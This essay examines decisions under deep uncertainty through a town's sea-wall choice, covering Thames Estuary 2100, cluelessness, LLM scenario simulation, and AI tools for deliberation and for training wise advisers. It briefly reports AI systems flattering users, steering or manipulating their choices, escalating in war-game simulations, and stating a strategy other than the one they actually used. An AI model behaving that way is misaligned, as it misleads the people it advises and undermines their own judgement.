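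The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, first published in 2012. It covers London's tidal defences, including the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against high tides. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes one of the plan's triggers. The authorities are to start raising the defences downstream of the barrier, by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the place, when the 0.1 per cent water level at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, passes 5.24 metres above the national reference height. The water has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the 0.1 per cent level in any year. Statisticians have to estimate that level from records and models, so people who disagree about the probabilities may also disagree about whether the trigger has been reached. For a small town, a plain average of the tide readings would be cruder but harder to dispute.

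The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says that the agency checks a list of indicators every 5 years, including the number of homes, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea-level rise, and updates the plan every 10. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, also from the agency, reports that the first full update brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what should eventually replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Higher defences upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open on more tides. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closing leaves too little time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. The agency is keeping all seven long-term options open until it makes the decision due by 2040.

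Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, which includes securing land for future defences. The estimate has risen by around half since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because existing defences deteriorated faster than expected. The agency also needs money for the staff who monitor and revise the plan.

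The London case shows that an organisation can revise a long plan on schedule, and even move a hard decision to an earlier date, which politicians seldom like doing. It can't show that London is better off than it would have been with an ordinary plan, because London could follow only one plan. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that following a single plan over time proves nothing about the method behind it unless the plan is compared with a competing one. They tested their own method on a simulated version of the Rhine problem and claim only that it deserves further trials.

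### Cluelessness

These methods compare only the effects that people have thought to include. A decision about a sea wall also has effects that nobody will trace. The builders' lorries might delay a bus and two strangers might start talking, and three centuries later the town might have several hundred inhabitants who would otherwise not have existed, one of whom may do something terrible. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, with no way of knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Lenman argues that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

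The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls cases like the delayed bus "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are less worrying than they look. Sending out the lorries might lead to a tyrant's birth, but keeping them at home might do so just as easily. Nobody has reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel out and the council can go by the effects it can foresee.

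She is more troubled by complex cluelessness, which arises when there are real reasons to think that one option's distant effects will be much better and others to think they will be much worse, with no clear way to weigh the two. If the town builds a low wall and it works, other towns may copy it and save thousands of homes. The same success may also persuade the national government to delay moving people away from the coast, so that far more people live there when the sea comes over the walls. Both stories are sensible, and they don't cancel out, because they involve different mechanisms of different strengths.

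A calculation shows why this threatens the methods above. Suppose each option's distant effects could raise or lower its cost by up to 1,000 million, independently of the other options. The maximum regrets become 2,080 million for the high wall, 2,030 million for the low wall and 2,190 million for no wall. Each has risen by 2,000 million, so their order hasn't changed. This corresponds to simple cluelessness. Now suppose the worst distant harm from the low wall is 1,060 million instead of 1,000 million. Its maximum regret rises to 2,090 million, and the high wall now has the lowest maximum regret. Nobody can estimate effects on later centuries to within 60 million, so once the council tries to include them, it can't use the regret table to choose between the walls.

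One reply is that most effects fade. The sea, later building and later governments will gradually undo whatever this council does, and by year 300 it may hardly matter which wall was built first. This is plausible for the concrete but less so for the dunes or for where a few thousand families settle, and some consequences of a decision may grow.

If the council has no evidence about the distant effects, its guess about them could as easily have come out the other way, and acting on that guess would let an arbitrary number outweigh a well-founded difference of 50 million. Bayesians disagree, because they think a rational person can attach a probability to anything. They would have the council make its best guess and act on it, even if that feels uncomfortable.

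Other philosophers let a person hold a set of probabilities at once. On one version of this view, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one member of the set. That might make all three of the town's options permissible, which wouldn't help the council choose but would leave room for other reasons. Lenman also leaves room for them, because he takes cluelessness as evidence against making morality depend wholly on consequences. The council represents the tenants of the two lowest streets, who are alive now, and its duties to them don't depend on what happens in the year 2900.

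This seems the most workable answer for a public body. Its drawback is that the council can defend the low wall only as the best way to meet its responsibilities over a period it can reason about, not as the best choice for the world over all time.

Different measures are needed for the possibility that nobody has thought of the relevant outcome. No search will find a future that the generator can't produce, and inviting outsiders to invent surprises only partly solves this problem. The remaining option is to prepare generally, by keeping some money in reserve and some land empty, and by having a council that can meet within a week. These measures help with many kinds of trouble, including kinds nobody has foreseen. But a council under pressure to save money will cut them first, because nobody can say which problem they are meant to solve.

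### Scenarios from language models

Thinking of uncertainties, inventing surprises and writing a scenario generator take time and skilled people. RAND could ask its own experts to do this work. AI systems might help most where there are no such experts, as in a small town.

Under the name "scenario planning on tap", Forethought describes a system that would do the whole job from a typed request. The council might enter its plan to build the low wall and raise it when the sea is up 32 centimetres, and ask what could happen. The system would then:

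1. fill in the details of the situation, letting the user choose some and mark others as things to vary;
2. pick out the main actors and forces, which here might include the council, an insurance company, the national government and the storms;
3. move forward in time, with a language model deciding what each actor does, as though it were a player in a role-playing game, and a "game-master" system judging what effect the decisions and background forces have;
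4. repeat this hundreds of times;
5. look for patterns across the runs, and return a summary of likely outcomes and turning points that the user can question.

The game-master replaces the equations in an ordinary scenario generator, which widens the range of events a scenario can contain. In one run, a council in year 40 might sell a supermarket the land it had reserved for the wall's wider base, an event that few engineers would think to program. But people can read equations and argue with them, whereas it is hard to inspect how a language model predicts what councils will do. Forethought expects any systematic bias in the game-master to contaminate everything that follows, and it notes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. The substitute tests it suggests include running the system on historical situations, using models trained only on earlier text.

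Foresight professionals already use language models for parts of their work exploring possible futures. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63 per cent of those used it to develop scenarios. The benefit they mentioned most was saving time (39 per cent), far ahead of new ideas (12 per cent). Their most common complaint (30 per cent) was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some respondents added that AI systems have trouble with improbable events and sudden breaks because they draw on existing knowledge.

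If the experts are right, the systems are weakest at what a council facing deep uncertainty needs. But the survey collected opinions and did not test any scenarios. The experts came from three professional networks, were judging the models of early 2025, and have some interest in believing that their own imagination is hard to replace. Of those with experience of AI, 43 per cent called it highly useful or essential, against 16 per cent of those without. Using AI may correct a prejudice against it, or people who find it useful may just be more likely to keep using it.

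### Can invented futures mislead?

A well-told scenario tends to seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a 1982 study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher figures, although a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the scenario more convincing by supplying a reason for the suspension.

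Language models are very good at supplying reasons, so a scenario they generate may well seem inevitable even when it is improbable. For example, a scenario of twelve steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only a 28 per cent chance of happening as described. The coherence of a generated scenario is therefore not evidence that it is probable.

A scenario can be useful without being probable if it shows people something they can check. Suppose that in one run the contractor can't raise the wall because the only road strong enough for the lorries runs through the part of town that floods. An engineer can quickly check this on a map. If it's true, the council has found a real weakness in its plan, however unreliable the system is in general. Robust decision making uses computers in the same way to search for failures.

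The percentages in the summary are another matter. If the wall holds in 970 of 1,000 runs, it is tempting to put 0.97 into the expected-cost formula. But the runs all come from one system, so they may all be wrong in the same way. When a share ρ of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand runs carry about as much information as ten, and no number of further runs will get the total above ten. If the game-master takes it for granted that councils act when a trigger fires, the council will act in every run, and the summary will show that delay is not a problem.

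Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that they were trained on different material, and much of their training material overlaps. In the survey by the World Economic Forum and OECD, practitioners worried about dependence on English-language, Western and historical data. A better remedy is to treat the game-master's assumptions as one more uncertainty. The council could order some runs in which its successors always put things off, some in which the national government breaks its promises, and some with rules written by the man from the pumping station. It would learn which assumptions its plan depends on, and it could ignore the percentages.

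Scenarios can also make an outcome seem more likely, even when everyone knows they are invented. The psychologist John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning the American presidential election afterwards thought a win more likely. A council that has watched fifty realistic simulations of waves breaking over the churchyard may spend far more on the wall than its own table justifies. It could just as easily spend too little if the simulations mostly show calm seas and a busy promenade.

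In a military crisis this could be far more dangerous. A government that has seen many simulated attacks may come to expect one and mistake an ambiguous troop movement for its start. If it then puts its own forces on alert, the other side's system may count the alert as a sign of hostile intent, and each side's precautions will seem to confirm the other's forecast. The simulations may also be biased towards conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes for no obvious reason. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a simulated leader's choices can depend more on the model than on the situation.

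The town could also make its own forecast come true by publishing it. If the council releases simulations in which the lowest streets flood, insurers may raise their prices there and families with savings may leave. The council may then decide that too little is left to protect.

Vivid scenarios can still help, because people also neglect dangers that they can't picture. Residents of a town that has never flooded may not take the ice-sheet expert seriously until they see a simulation of water in their high street. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for decisions like this one. The council can reduce the risk of being misled by agreeing on its measures and its trigger before anyone watches a simulation, and by asking, for each of the three options, for an equally detailed scenario in which that option turns out to be a mistake.

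## Designs for AI systems that help people deliberate

The many AI systems proposed to help people deliberate differ mainly in how they would affect the user's thinking. Some would supply information. Others would ask questions, step in before a mistake, or work out which option fits the user's own principles. Most designs for individuals exist only as sketches, but researchers have run experiments with some systems for groups.

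### Informing

One of Forethought's sketches, published in January 2026 as a rough research note, describes a system for "deep briefing". It would give anyone the kind of decision brief that a minister gets from a team of analysts, and it would do so almost at once. The work has three stages:

1. **Context gathering.** The system talks briefly with the user about the decision and what matters to them. It then reads any emails and files the user has opened to it and does some preliminary research.
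2. **Analysis from several perspectives.** It looks for precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they have, generates options and searches them for weak points. It also identifies what nobody knows yet. If finding out would take effort, doing so becomes one of the options.
3. **Adaptive synthesis.** It writes a brief that sets out the leading options and the tradeoffs between them, with a level of confidence for each point. The user can expand any part, or change an assumption and have the system repeat the analysis.

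Suppose a town clerk asks an AI system for a brief on three options for a sea wall. The system finds that experts disagree about the chance of a fast rise in sea level. It adds a fourth option, moving the lowest streets inland, lists the village down the coast among the affected parties, and suggests surveying the old foundations before the council chooses. The councillors now have a better list of options and know which numbers are uncertain. Their aims haven't changed, so a councillor whose cellar flooded probably still wants the high wall.

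A brief has to leave most things out, and minority views are easy to lose. If the council received 300 responses to its consultation and nine came from the two lowest streets, a summary of the most common themes would probably omit those nine. A system that learns about the town from the council's email will learn a lot about the hotel owner, who writes every week, and nothing about tenants who have never written. The option to expand a section helps only readers who suspect that something is missing. The council could instead require every brief to list the people who might lose their homes, however few of them responded.

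Forethought expects two technical difficulties. First, much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, so the system may never receive it. For example, a pumping station operator may know things about the drains that nobody has written down. Second, language models give better advice on standard situations than on ones where the right choice depends on the details of the case. Forethought relies on people to check the analysis at first, which will catch some of these gaps, but people save the most time by skipping the check.

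### Questioning

The callous planner already understood what the tenants would lose, so more information would not have improved the planner's judgement. Another group of designs focuses on the user's reasons for a decision.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose a system that would discuss moral problems with its user, as an alternative to the biotechnology some philosophers had suggested for making people morally better. The assistant would supply relevant facts, ask what the user means by a word such as "fair", point out where an argument doesn't follow, and test whether a judgement stands up to ethical criticism, but the user would still draw the conclusion. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, argues that AI could do better than human teaching at moral enhancement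 only if it aimed to increase people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves, rather than to influence their behaviour directly.

A researcher told Nautilus, after ChatGPT had become famous, that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to question them in this way, and Forethought notes that many people already use chatbots for something similar. Its own version, "reflection scaffolding", has more features. The system builds a psychological map of the user, stored in encrypted form on the user's device, and agrees with the user on what kind of help to give. It may watch the user's face by video for signs of emotion. In conversation, it keeps most of its reasoning hidden and lets the user do most of the talking. It asks a question, repeats back something the user has said, or objects when something seems wrong. A separate module looks for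 signs of a mental health crisis and refers the user to an expert.

Suppose a councillor tells such a system that the town must protect everyone equally, but also that she supports leaving two streets outside the wall. The system asks who she means by "everyone", and she notices the conflict for the first time. She could move the line of the wall, or decide that by "everyone" she had meant everyone who pays property tax. Either change would make her consistent, so the question makes her examine her reasons but doesn't ensure that she ends up with better ones. She would have to give the second answer at a public meeting, though, and that might make her reconsider.

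Questions can also steer her judgement, even when they contain no false statements. A system might ask her how many families would lose their homes, or how much the longer wall would add to each household's tax bill. She will probably reach a different conclusion if all the questions are about homes than if they are all about tax. If the system doesn't show its reasoning, she can't see which questions it considered and dropped. She could ask it for the question that a supporter of the opposite plan would most want her to answer, and insist that it ask the same questions about every option. This reduces the problem, though somebody still has to choose the questions.

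A system that helps people reflect may end up doing the reflecting for them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, examined six journaling apps for this risk. One of them, Mindsera, automatically summarises the writer's mental state, and might report 25 per cent stress and 75 per cent frustration. Kim and colleagues worry that a summary which appears as soon as somebody stops writing will pre-empt their own interpretation. They also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps:

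- Sixteen preferred to start the reflection themselves, always or mostly.
- Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts.
- All 20 rated AI help in expanding an entry, for example with prompts, as very or moderately helpful. Fifteen said the same about help in condensing one.

These are the preferences of a very small group, and the survey didn't measure whether people who use the apps reflect less than they used to. The claim that too much automation erodes the ability therefore rests mainly on the philosophical argument, which draws on Aristotle's view that a choice has to originate in the person who makes it. Even so, a councillor can take the easy precaution of writing down her own view of the two streets, with reasons, before she opens the assistant.

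The people who would gain most from being questioned may be the least likely to allow it. Forethought makes this point about important decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It also applies to the council member who thinks that anyone who doubts the plan can't do arithmetic.

### Warning

Forethought's "guardian angels" would run in the background and intervene when the user was about to do something regrettable. The system follows the user's messages, documents and calendar. Some detectors look for legal, financial, ethical or personal risks, and others for signs that the user is tired, hurried or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the system does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a gentle question or gives an explicit warning with its reasons. The user can also let it alert somebody they trust. Forethought suggests that developers start with something simple,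 such as a guard against angry emails.

The main obstacle to a system that warns people about actions they would regret is false alarms, because most of what people do is harmless. Suppose a town clerk sends 200 emails a week and would regret one of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of regrettable emails and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will produce about eleven warnings a week, ten of them mistaken. By the end of the month the clerk will be dismissing them unread. For half the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent. Forethought accepts that people won't tolerate such a system until it is highly reliable.

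Developers can collect thousands of emails that people regretted by the next morning, but few examples of regretted sea walls. A warning system is therefore unlikely to recognise a bad wall, but it could recognise a lapse in procedure, such as when a council is about to sign a contract before the foundation survey has come back, or when nobody has called the vote on raising the wall even though the tide gauge has passed 32 centimetres.

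It also matters whose regret the system tries to prevent. Forethought calls closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels". A contractor who supplied the council's software might welcome a version that warned only against delay.

### Judging by the user's principles

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would recommend an action. The user tells the system which moral principles to apply, and the system gathers the facts and works out which option best fits those principles. They based it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal interest in the case and is perfectly consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which would give everybody the same verdict, the advisor gives a verdict that depends on the principles its user chose.

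A councillor might enter three principles: never risk a bill above 150 million, keep the beach, and otherwise choose the cheapest option. The first rules out building nothing, which could cost 300 million. The second rules out the high wall. That leaves the low wall. If she had been campaigning for the high one, she has learned that her campaign conflicts with her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that advice of this kind respects the user's autonomy. They also think it would help people reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit.

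But a system built on a user's present principles has no basis for correcting them. The callous planner would enter one principle, to minimise total cost, and the advisor would recommend leaving the two streets outside. He already agrees, so nothing prompts him to adjust. Designers could add some principles that no user may switch off, such as counting tenants and owners equally. But they would then need a defensible way to choose those principles, and the advice would no longer rest only on the user's values. A smaller change would be to show the planner what the advisor recommends to somebody who enters a tenant's principles. He could ignore it, but he would see that his answer depends on the principle he entered.

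Nautilus's interviewee raises a different objection, that such systems don't improve people's ability to make their own decisions. This matters more for a council that will face some version of the same question for 80 years than for somebody making a one-time choice with little time.

### Imitating the user

*Guardian Angels*, a mid-2026 proposal by the essayist Gwern, uses a name that Forethought also uses, but for a very different system. It would be a language model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences. Gwern thinks that chatbots serve their owners' interests and will increasingly replace their users, and wants a system that amplifies one person instead. Gwern has founded a start-up to pursue the idea.

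Developers would begin with a model that has no fixed chatbot personality and train it on everything the user has written, including emails, chat logs and notes, then keep training it as new text came in. Each correction from the user would change the model permanently, whereas correcting an ordinary chatbot leaves the model itself unchanged. To find gaps in the model's information about the user, the system could compare the answers predicted by several copies with slightly different training. When the predictions differ, the user would get the question and the system would train on the reply. The questions should become rarer over time, until the user gets only a few hard ones a day and spends the rest of their effort deciding what is worth doing.

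A councillor's AI model might read 400 pages of planning documents overnight and draft her objections in her own style. If copies of the model predict different answers to whether she would accept a cheaper wall that meant losing the churchyard, it asks her. She may never have thought about this, in which case she has to form a preference to answer, rather than report one she already has.

Gwern argues that people could trust such a model as much as they trust themselves, because it shares their values. But the councillor has good reason not to trust herself about everything, and a model that learns from her emails will learn her biases along with her values. Gwern wants the model to produce what the user would have produced, only better, and to help the user develop their ideals. However, the model can't learn what counts as better from imitation alone, and Gwern also rules out steering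 the user in any way that doesn't derive from the user. Other people would then have to correct the councillor, or she would have to correct herself in response to good enough questions.

The proposal included plans for a prototype in summer 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing. One test would be whether it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged. Success would show that the model can write like its user, which is only part of deciding like its user. *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a reply to Gwern, suggests testing a model on recordings of its user's browsing that developers have kept out of its training. A model could do very well on that test by predicting habits that the user would like to break.

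### The Habermas Machine

All these designs serve one person at a time, but a council has several members, and a town full of people who disagree with them and with each other. The best-known AI system for such groups is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in the journal *Science*, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system takes written opinions from people who disagree and looks for a statement that they can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

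1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The leading statements go to the group, whose members rank them for real.
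5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group votes again.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a simulated election. Suppose five residents discuss what to do about the two lowest streets. The candidate statements include extending the wall around the streets, leaving them outside it, and rehousing the tenants elsewhere in the town before giving the streets up.

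| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tenants | Extend the wall | Rehouse | Leave outside |
| Two taxpayers | Leave outside | Rehouse | Extend the wall |
| One shopkeeper | Rehouse | Extend the wall | Leave outside |

If each person voted for one statement, rehousing would come last, with a single vote. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Rehousing wins because it beats both extending the wall and leaving the streets outside, each by three to two. The council would learn that people with opposite interests could accept rehousing, which nobody had campaigned for, and their critiques would show what they still object to. The council would still have to make the decision, without any new information about the sea.

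In the experiments, which had 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the AI-generated statement to a human mediator's in 56 per cent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead. Speed is the more practical advantage, because the system took seconds and the human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided after using the system, unlike groups that held a discussion with no mediator. The team found similar results in a further sample that matched the population of the United Kingdom.

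The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed, so just asking a chatbot to summarise a group's opinions may not work as well. The reward model was small and already old in 2024, but it predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model because the team had trained it on rankings from real participants. Today's general-purpose models might predict them as well as the reward model did.

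Participants saw no significant difference between the AI and human statements in how well they included the minority position. An analysis of the text found that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. This is reassuring for small groups, but it may not hold for larger ones, because the groups had at most five members and even a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group.

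### From five people to a town

The political scientist James Fishkin holds that democracies struggle to combine equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. Elections give everyone an equal vote but don't require voters to deliberate, while citizens' assemblies deliberate carefully but include few people. Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease this conflict, and they describe a system that would include 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. It would find a common statement for each table, then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

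A small minority's view could still be lost at the first level. If 80 of the 1,000 residents are tenants from the two streets and the system seats people at random, about 43 tables will have no tenants, and tenants will almost never be the majority at any table. Their objection might appear as a clause in some of the 100 statements and then be dropped when the system combines them. The council could seat the tenants together at eight tables, which would give them eight statements of their own, but their objection could still be dropped when these are combined with the other 92. Tessler and colleagues call for tests of the whole approach in real settings. They also warn that seeking wide endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. In this example, the final statement might say that the town should be safe and spend its money carefully.

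The system also assumes that people write what they believe. In the example of the five residents, the two tenants might falsely claim that they would rather be flooded than moved. The reward model would then predict that they prefer being left outside to rehousing. Rehousing would lose four to one to leaving the streets outside, and it would drop out under the Schulze method. The tenants would have given up a compromise to gamble on a tie between their favourite and their worst outcome. The experiments are weak evidence of how often people would try this in a real dispute, because no participant had a house at stake.

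*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never thought consensus should be the organising aim of discussion. Tessler and colleagues meet part of this objection by counting a statement of what the group disagrees about as part of common ground. A council would often find this more useful than a statement of agreement alone. If residents agree on rehousing but disagree about who should pay, the council knows what to put on the next meeting's agenda.

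Another objection is that the participants in the experiments never spoke to one another, which freed them from worrying about what others would think but gave them no chance to build trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the statistics are sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic discussion. An older design, tested in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), does more of this. One person in an online political argument had an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The partners of people with the assistant rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak. Policy positions did not change, which could disappoint a council that needs agreement by a deadline but could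 be an advantage where residents have to go on living next to each other.

People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study of how information about AI involvement affects people's willingness to join a deliberation. It concludes that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. The study didn't show participants what an AI mediator would write, so they might become more willing with experience. If these groups stay away, though, the final statement will represent only the people who took part.

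### The moral graph

The Habermas Machine looks for what people will accept, given the opinions they arrive with. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman published a method that goes further, for judging whether one value is wiser than another in a particular situation. They meant it for deciding which values an AI system should follow, but a council could use the same steps.

A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult case. It asks what they would pay attention to when making a choice, and turns the answer into a short description of a value. Participants then read a story about someone who has switched from acting on one value to acting on another in that kind of situation, and say whether the person has become wiser. Each yes strengthens an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form a "moral graph", in which the values with the most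 support from the others rank highest for that situation.

The team tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advising a girl considering an abortion. About 89 per cent felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top although nobody had marked these people as experts.

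For the two streets, many residents might start with a value such as compensating people at the full market price. A woman whose family had to leave another town might say she would look for whether neighbours can move together. Few people would have thought of that, but many might recognise it as wiser after reading it. The council would then have a reason to build one new street instead of handing out 40 separate payments. This improves on a system that works only from each user's present principles, because people can endorse a value they didn't start with.

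The method records people's judgements that something is wiser, and those people may all be mistaken in the same way. Language models write the stories, and a story can make almost any change of heart look like growth. The high approval figures show that participants accepted the process, which has some political value, but they don't show that the top values are wise. The project was one of ten that OpenAI funded in 2023 to find ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed that programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several mostly unstated assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

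### Sending a model instead

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with faster mediators, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Gwern suggests a similar use for personal models, which could take part in politics on their users' behalf and consult them only when unsure. A legislature's models could hold a debate within minutes.

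The town could have a thousand such models argue about the wall every night until the council votes. The price would be a problem at first, since Gwern recommends designing for more than $1,000 a month per user, which comes to over a million dollars a month for a thousand residents. Costs may fall quickly, but the residents would still have no part in the debate. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups moved closer together after reading and criticising statements themselves. If models do that work, the residents' opinions will stay the same even when the models reach an agreement. The council might do better to use the overnight debate to prepare for a meeting, where the tenants and the taxpayers can respond for themselves to the two or three statements that survive it.

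## Training an AI adviser and testing its advice

All of these designs run on language models, so the quality of their advice depends on how developers train the models. A model trained to predict text learns what people usually say, and Chang warns that it can become a "popularity parrot", which repeats an idea because it is common. If most documents about threatened towns recommend a wall, the model will probably recommend one too. To get better advice than the average document contains, developers need to add a further stage of training and decide what it should reward.

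Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four approaches. It was part of a prize-winning entry in the 2024 essay competition. Developers could train a model to imitate wise people, reward it for answers that people rate as wise, work out the principles of wisdom and train it to follow them, or have it pick sayings from a fixed collection. Leong calls his assessments "hot-takes", and they rest on argument rather than experiments.

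### Imitating wise people

Leong favours imitation, in which developers would choose several people they consider wise and train a separate model on each person's writing and conversations. A council could then consult imitations of a hydrologist, a philosopher and a retired harbour master, and have them discuss the wall with one another.

The main attraction of an imitation is that developers can check its accuracy without waiting to find out whether its advice is wise, which could take years. If the model predicts that the hydrologist would advise against the high wall, they can ask her. For someone who has died, they can keep part of the person's writing out of the training data and test whether the model predicts it. A living person can also answer the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain, and reconsider views that seem to conflict. Leong expects users to trust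 imitations less blindly than a single "wise" system, because the imitations would often disagree.

He wants to keep the people separate because principles that work well in one person's outlook can be foolish when mixed with someone else's. Warren Buffett might give wise advice on getting rich, and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but someone who followed half of Buffett's advice and half of the Dalai Lama's might achieve neither wealth nor spiritual growth.

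Imitation could fail because the wisest people may refuse to take part. A model may also pick up a person's style more easily than her judgement, since her letters record her conclusions but not everything she noticed before reaching them. Somebody also has to choose whom to imitate, so a council that wants a wall could pick three people who favour building one. Leong replies that every method involves such choices, and that this one at least makes them visible.

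A bigger problem for long-run decisions is that none of these people has faced the situation the town will be in. Leong argues that choosing a person also means choosing how she reasons about unfamiliar cases, including whether she notices that they are unfamiliar. That may be true of the person, but her records contain few such cases, so the imitation will have the least data on the cases where the council most needs advice. In comments that AI Impacts published on an earlier draft, the judge Linh Chi Nguyen found the comparison of approaches useful but was not convinced that imitation was the best.

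### Rewarding answers

Leong's "direct approach" is the standard way to train a chatbot. People write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. The approach is practical and powerful, but it rewards whatever raters like.

Leong thinks raters are poor judges of wisdom because people disagree about what it is and usually need to see it across many situations over a long time to recognise it. Raters also interpret answers charitably. A rater may approve of "respect the sea" because he thinks it means leaving the dunes alone, while a later user may think it means building as high as possible. Questions that call for wisdom also tend to reveal what the asker already thinks, which makes sycophancy easy.

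Evidence from 2026 suggests this is a real danger. *The Judgment Paradox* describes a 2,405-participant study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that 11 leading models affirmed users' positions 49 per cent more than people did. Participants preferred the sycophantic answers and trusted them more, so developers who train on such preferences will reward flattery. Using expert raters may not solve the problem. The same article reports that experts agree on only about 63 per cent of preference tasks. If each task is a choice between two answers, coin tosses would produce 50 per cent agreement.

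Training usually scores a model's output and not its reasoning, so an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only if the combination is correct. Suppose a practice case includes a flood record covering only twenty years. If the model writes that the record is too short but relies on it anyway, it gets no reward. It has to both identify the gap and act on it, perhaps by asking for older records. In another version, developers first train the model to recognise when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate, and then train it to carry the strategy out.

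This improves on rewarding answers alone, but someone still has to decide which strategy is correct. Sensible people could disagree about whether the council should defer to the famous engineer or to the man from the pumping station. The strategy a model reports may also differ from the process that produced its answer. If so, the training may only teach it to name the strategy that graders expect.

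Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will give current models human-level metacognition. Developers might then have to change the system itself, for example by adding a checkpoint that stops the model when its confidence falls too low, or a separate module that looks for contradictions in its draft.

### Principles, proverbs and datasets

Leong expects the principled approach to fail because researchers would probably never finish working out what wisdom is, and a partial theory would have large blind spots. People would also still have to rate how well the model followed the principles, so the problems with rating would remain. Picking sayings from a fixed collection is easy and fairly safe, since a model that can't write its own text has less opportunity to manipulate people. But this method gives users little help in applying the sayings, and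 the collection may contain nothing about their situation.

Gabriel Recchia's *Should we just be building more datasets?*, another prize-winner in the competition, proposes training models in specific skills that contribute to wisdom. These include spotting contradictions between the implications of earlier and later claims in a long argument, and identifying the harmful side effects of a plan. To train the first skill, developers could collect planning documents and plant a contradiction in each. One document might assume on page 12 that nobody will build behind the wall, but on page 150 count the property tax from 300 new houses there. Because the developers know where the contradiction is, they can score the model's answer without anyone judging whether it is wise.

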